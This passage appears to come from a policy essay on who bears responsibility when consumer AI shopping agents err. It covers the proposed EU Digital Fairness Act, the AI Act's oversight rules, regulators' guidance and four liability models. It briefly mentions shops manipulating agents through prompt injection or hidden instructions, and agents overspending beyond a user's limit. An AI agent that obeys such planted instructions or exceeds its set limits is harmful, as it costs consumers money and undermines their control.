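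An agent can skip the checkout page and order through an API, a channel designed for software, where there is no button to label. Busch concludes that sellers then cannot comply with some rules. Disclosure rules also suit agents poorly, because they are meant to keep information short enough for a person to read. An agent can process forty pages of terms in seconds and may need them in a different format.

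He also identifies risks that the older rules were not designed for. A shop's agent may steer customers towards the shop's products without their noticing. Websites can manipulate an agent through prompt injection. EU law protects consumers from "dark patterns" (interfaces designed to manipulate them), but it has no equivalent protection for their agents. When an agent buys the wrong thing, existing rules give little guidance on how the consumer, the provider and the seller should share the loss.

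He first recommends settling whether contracts made through agents are valid. He also proposes "compliance by protocol", which means building the required information, consent and means of redress into the technical standards that agents use to buy things. Google's signed mandates are an early example, though disputes over vague instructions would remain. The companies that write the protocols would in effect decide how consumers exercise their rights, unless regulators set the requirements.

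Busch would also adjust the rules to the product. An agent that asks its user to confirm every step needs less regulation than one that buys things on its own, and an agent inside a marketplace raises different concerns from an independent one. He acknowledges that early rules may fit the technology badly but considers delay the greater danger, because the EU regulated online platforms only after a few had become dominant. The banks' new terms support his view, since they show companies already setting their own rules while legislators wait.

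### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

CERRE's *The Digital Fairness Act and the Future of EU Consumer Law* had called shopping by agents the "blind spot" in the political debate, though some politicians had noticed it. Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Mehr Kontrolle für KI-Agenten* (2026) reported that in August a minister in the German state of Baden-Württemberg called for EU rules because agents can misunderstand a task at the consumer's expense.

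The European Commission published its proposal for the *Digital Fairness Act* on 11 November 2026. Article 26 deals with consumer contracts that AI agents conclude. The act would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation, which applies directly in all 27 member states, whereas a directive needs a separate law in each.

The regulation would place duties on traders, meaning people and companies that deal with consumers in the course of business. A company that sells a shopping agent and an airline that sells the ticket are both traders, while the sleeping user is not. The proposal includes transparency duties on AI agents. In *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of reactions from German academics, Busch says the agent rules are meant to ensure that consumers control automated purchasing decisions.

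A software-enforced spending limit would give an absent user better control than a confirmation screen, which would delay even a $380 ticket until morning. Disclosure helps less, because a notice that the agent may exceed its budget would warn the user of the risk but not reduce it.

Other parts of the proposal could also apply to agents. Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise seriously distort their economic behaviour. A provider whose settings page repeatedly prompts users to choose "always allow" might break that rule. It is less clear whether a shop would break it by hiding instructions that only software reads. The shop would be deceiving the agent, not the consumer, but it would still distort what the consumer buys, so a regulator could argue that the rule applies. Article 29 would ban conduct that undermines compliance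 with the new digital rules. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) say in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that this includes interface design, so a company couldn't satisfy a duty to offer a control by offering one that is almost impossible to find.

### Penalties, and what national law still decides

EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that a breach of the proposal's digital fairness chapter would automatically count as an unfair practice, so an authority would not also have to show that the practice was unfair under the general test.

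The largest fines come from a separate enforcement reform, as Benton (2026) explains in *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*. Under that reform, the Commission itself could investigate infringements widespread across the EU and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For coordinated cases that national authorities handle, national law must allow a maximum fine of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned, or at least €2 million where no turnover figure is available. The Commission could therefore fine a provider with worldwide turnover of €2 billion up to €120 million. If €300 million of that turnover came from the countries concerned, the national maximum would have to be at least €12 million.

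A fine doesn't refund the traveller or cancel the sale. The 2005 directive leaves the validity, formation and effect of contracts to national law, and the Commission says it is carrying over the directive's substance. The proposal also covers fairness in contracts only where a commercial practice is involved. Whether the $900 purchase binds the user would therefore still depend mainly on the contract law of, say, France or Germany. Busch's first recommendation, a clear answer on validity, would remain at least partly unmet.

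Existing EU law requires member states to give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to remedies such as compensation or a price reduction, and those remedies would also cover breaches of the new duties. A user who lost $500 because a provider unlawfully failed to offer a required control could seek a remedy, but would have to prove that the failure caused the loss.

### Reactions to the proposal

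In the German collection, Busch considers the rules on shopping agents especially important and says they fill a gap left by the AI Act and the EU's law on online platforms. The European consumer organisation BEUC supports the proposal as a whole in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*. Sibony and colleagues are more reserved and list AI agents among the subjects on which it is still unclear whether the proposal delivers a high level of protection.

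In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that the European Commission leaves people to protect themselves from practices that companies deliberately design and test. Her main example is addictive features such as endless scrolling. The Commission's proposal largely requires companies to give users a way to turn them off. The Commission had considered requiring these features to be off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models. Among people who supported EU action in its consultation, 58% preferred that users opt in.

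She leaves the agent rules for separate analysis, but her argument applies to them. A spending limit that users must find and switch on protects the careful ones, who were probably at less risk. A default that stops the agent from paying until the user names a maximum would protect everyone, and users would only have to answer one extra question.

EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) carries a statement in which three retail trade associations ask legislators to concentrate on enforcement and real gaps in the law, without adding burdens on businesses that already comply. The owner of a small shop could reasonably ask why they should redesign their checkout because other companies sell unreliable agents. This objection is a good reason to place most of the new duties on the agent's provider and only simple ones, such as honouring a limit it has received, on the shop.

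Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still have to negotiate the text. The proposed rules would apply 12 months after they enter into force and, according to the timetable cited in the German collection, would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act already requires oversight of AI, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It divides the oversight duties between the company that supplies the system and the organisation that uses it.

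Article 14 requires the supplier, which the Act calls the provider, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse its decisions, and stop it safely. The design must also help the overseer stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

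Article 26 of the AI Act places duties on the "deployer", meaning whoever uses an AI system under their own authority. Deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bakery that uses an agent to sort job applications overnight would be a deployer. An owner who works alone is also the overseer and has to know enough about the system to question its rankings.

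The traveller has none of these duties, for two reasons. Booking flights is not a high-risk use, and the definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities. The second exclusion applies even when the system is high-risk. For example, someone who tries an emotion-recognition app on their family has no duties as a deployer, but the company that sold it must still meet Article 14.

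The exemption is sensible for the user, because few households could appoint a trained overseer. But it doesn't transfer the user's duties to anyone else, so the Act doesn't require anyone to oversee a consumer agent that isn't high-risk, even when it works all night.

The oversight duties follow the same postponed timetable as the Act's logging duties. They apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts. Violations can then cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms. But appointing a competent person doesn't guarantee that they will catch mistakes, as Ben Green's criticism of oversight rules suggests. To find out, a regulator would have to test the bakery's overseer with some badly ranked applications.

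### Official guidance on agents

Companies described a division of duties before governments did. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a paper OpenAI published in December 2023, distinguishes between the model's developer, the company that deploys the system and the user. In one of its examples, an agent is supposed to get supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. More than one party could have prevented this, for example by making the model more reliable or by requiring approval for large purchases.

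The paper recommended that companies test whether an agent suits its task, restrict what it can do, set cautious defaults, make its work understandable, monitor it automatically, and ensure it can be traced and interrupted. It also argued that at least one human or organisation should be accountable for every direct harm that would otherwise go uncompensated. That is a demanding principle for a company to propose, but the paper left open who should be accountable. It presented its practices as a starting point for discussion, not as commitments.

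Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework in January 2026 for organisations that deploy AI agents. It advises that these organisations should limit an agent's tools and data before it starts, decide which steps need human approval, and test and monitor the agent throughout its use. The authority expects people to remain accountable and recognises that reviewers can come to trust a system too much.

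It also covers the responsibility of end users, though the organisation has to make that possible by explaining what the agent can do and training the staff who work with it. This resembles the division suggested above, in which a user's duty depends on what a company has supplied. An employer can train its accountant to supervise a purchasing agent, but the company behind a travel app can't train millions of customers, so it has to rely on clear questions and safe defaults.

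British regulators have mostly applied existing law. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, said in a January 2026 paper that organisations remain responsible for how their agents use personal information. The Competition and Markets Authority has told businesses that they are responsible for what their AI agents do to customers, much as they would be for an employee, even if another company built the agent. The authority can fine a business up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law.

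This guidance is more useful to a customer dealing with a company's agent than to a user whose own agent misbehaves. British data protection law, like the EU's AI Act, exempts purely personal activity. The provider would therefore be easier to question than the traveller about personal details in the email to the employer.

### Four ways to allocate responsibility

Legislators who want a general rule for consumer agents could hold the user responsible for everything the agent does, treat the provider as the operator, require a named professional supervisor, or pool losses through insurance.

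| | Ability to prevent harm | Ability to pay | Incentives | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user answers for everything | Good before the task, poor once it starts | Often low | Users set limits, but companies gain little by fixing faults | Low prices, though people who can't afford a mistake stay away |
| The provider is the operator | High, since it can test the agent and block actions | Usually higher, but a start-up may fail | Providers fix faults, while some users take less care | Somewhat higher prices and perhaps fewer small providers |
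| A named professional supervises | Fair for a few held actions, poor for continuous watching | Depends on the supervisor's employer | Good only if the employer also bears the loss | Expensive for everyday tasks |
| Insurance pools the loss | None directly | High, up to the policy's limit | Weak unless premiums follow each provider's record | A modest cost for most users, with unusual agents hard to insure |

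Suppose an AI travel agent exceeds its spending limit on one night in 5,000 and wastes $500 each time. The expected loss is 10 cents a night.

**The user answers for everything.** The banks' new terms try to create a rule close to this one. It is simple, and sellers know whom to charge. But the user in the flight case set a limit, and the provider's software didn't follow it. Making the user pay can't directly improve that software, and the user may not have the money to cover a hotel owner's $20,000 claim. Supporters can reply that users who bear the losses will switch to better agents, which puts pressure on providers, but users would need to know which agents are better. Someone who uses the product fifty times a year is unlikely to see a failure that occurs once in 5,000 nights, and companies don't routinely publish failure rates.

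**The provider is the operator.** Here the provider is responsible for the agent's conduct, much as a British self-driving entity will be responsible for a car's. In the example, it could cover the overspending by adding about 10 cents to the price of each night, and it would save money by fixing the spending check. But users might become careless if someone else pays, and careful customers would then subsidise them. The provider could address this by charging the user a small fixed share, as card law does with its $50 cap, and by refusing claims from people who entered false instructions or ignored a known problem. It could also recover money from the developer when the fault was in the model.

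This allocation is harder to apply when someone runs open-source software at home. It seems natural to treat the person who assembled and launched the agent as its provider, since they chose its tools and instructions. That person may be unable to pay, but any rule that relies on the person responsible has the same problem. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the EU's new product liability rules wouldn't help a customer who has lost only money either.

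**A named professional could supervise the agent.** Germany requires something similar for driverless vehicles. For consumer agents, the objection is cost. If a supervisor earns $30 an hour and oversees 50 agents, each agent's share of an eight-hour night is $4.80, which is 48 times the expected loss from overspending. The supervisor might also lose concentration, or become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they had little control over.

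A supervisor is easier to justify when more money is at stake. If the agent were moving a $200,000 house deposit with the same failure rate, the expected loss would be $40 a night, and a supervisor who caught more than 12% of the errors would be worth the cost. Anthropic's paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, so a supervisor who clicked through a long series of prompts might only just be worth paying. A professional who examined only the held payment, with the account details and the buyer's instructions side by side, should do much better. Holding the payment until the buyer wakes up would usually be cheaper than hiring a supervisor, so a supervisor is most useful when a large transaction can't wait.

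**Insurance spreads the loss across customers.** For the overspending alone, someone who used the agent on 100 nights a year would pay about $10 plus the insurer's costs. An insurer can also pay the hotel owner without waiting for the user, provider and developer to settle a long dispute. But insured people have less reason to prevent losses, and insurers have little experience pricing cover for agents that change every few months. One faulty update could also affect every customer on the same night, which is much harder to insure than scattered accidents.

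Insurers can address part of this by making each provider pay the first share of every loss and by charging more for agents with poor records. They could also require spending checks and activity logs, and cap what they pay for a single faulty update. Premiums would be imprecise at first but would improve as claims accumulated. These measures work best if the provider buys the cover, because a premium paid by the customer gives the provider no reason to fix its software.

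When nobody can find an agent's operator, only a shared fund could compensate the victim. In Britain, motor insurers pay a levy to fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. A levy on companies that sell agents or access to models could finance a similar fund for agents. The operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh used models from several companies, so the levy might have reached that agent indirectly. It would not reach someone who runs a free model on their own computer, and the paying companies would object to covering harm by software they never sold.
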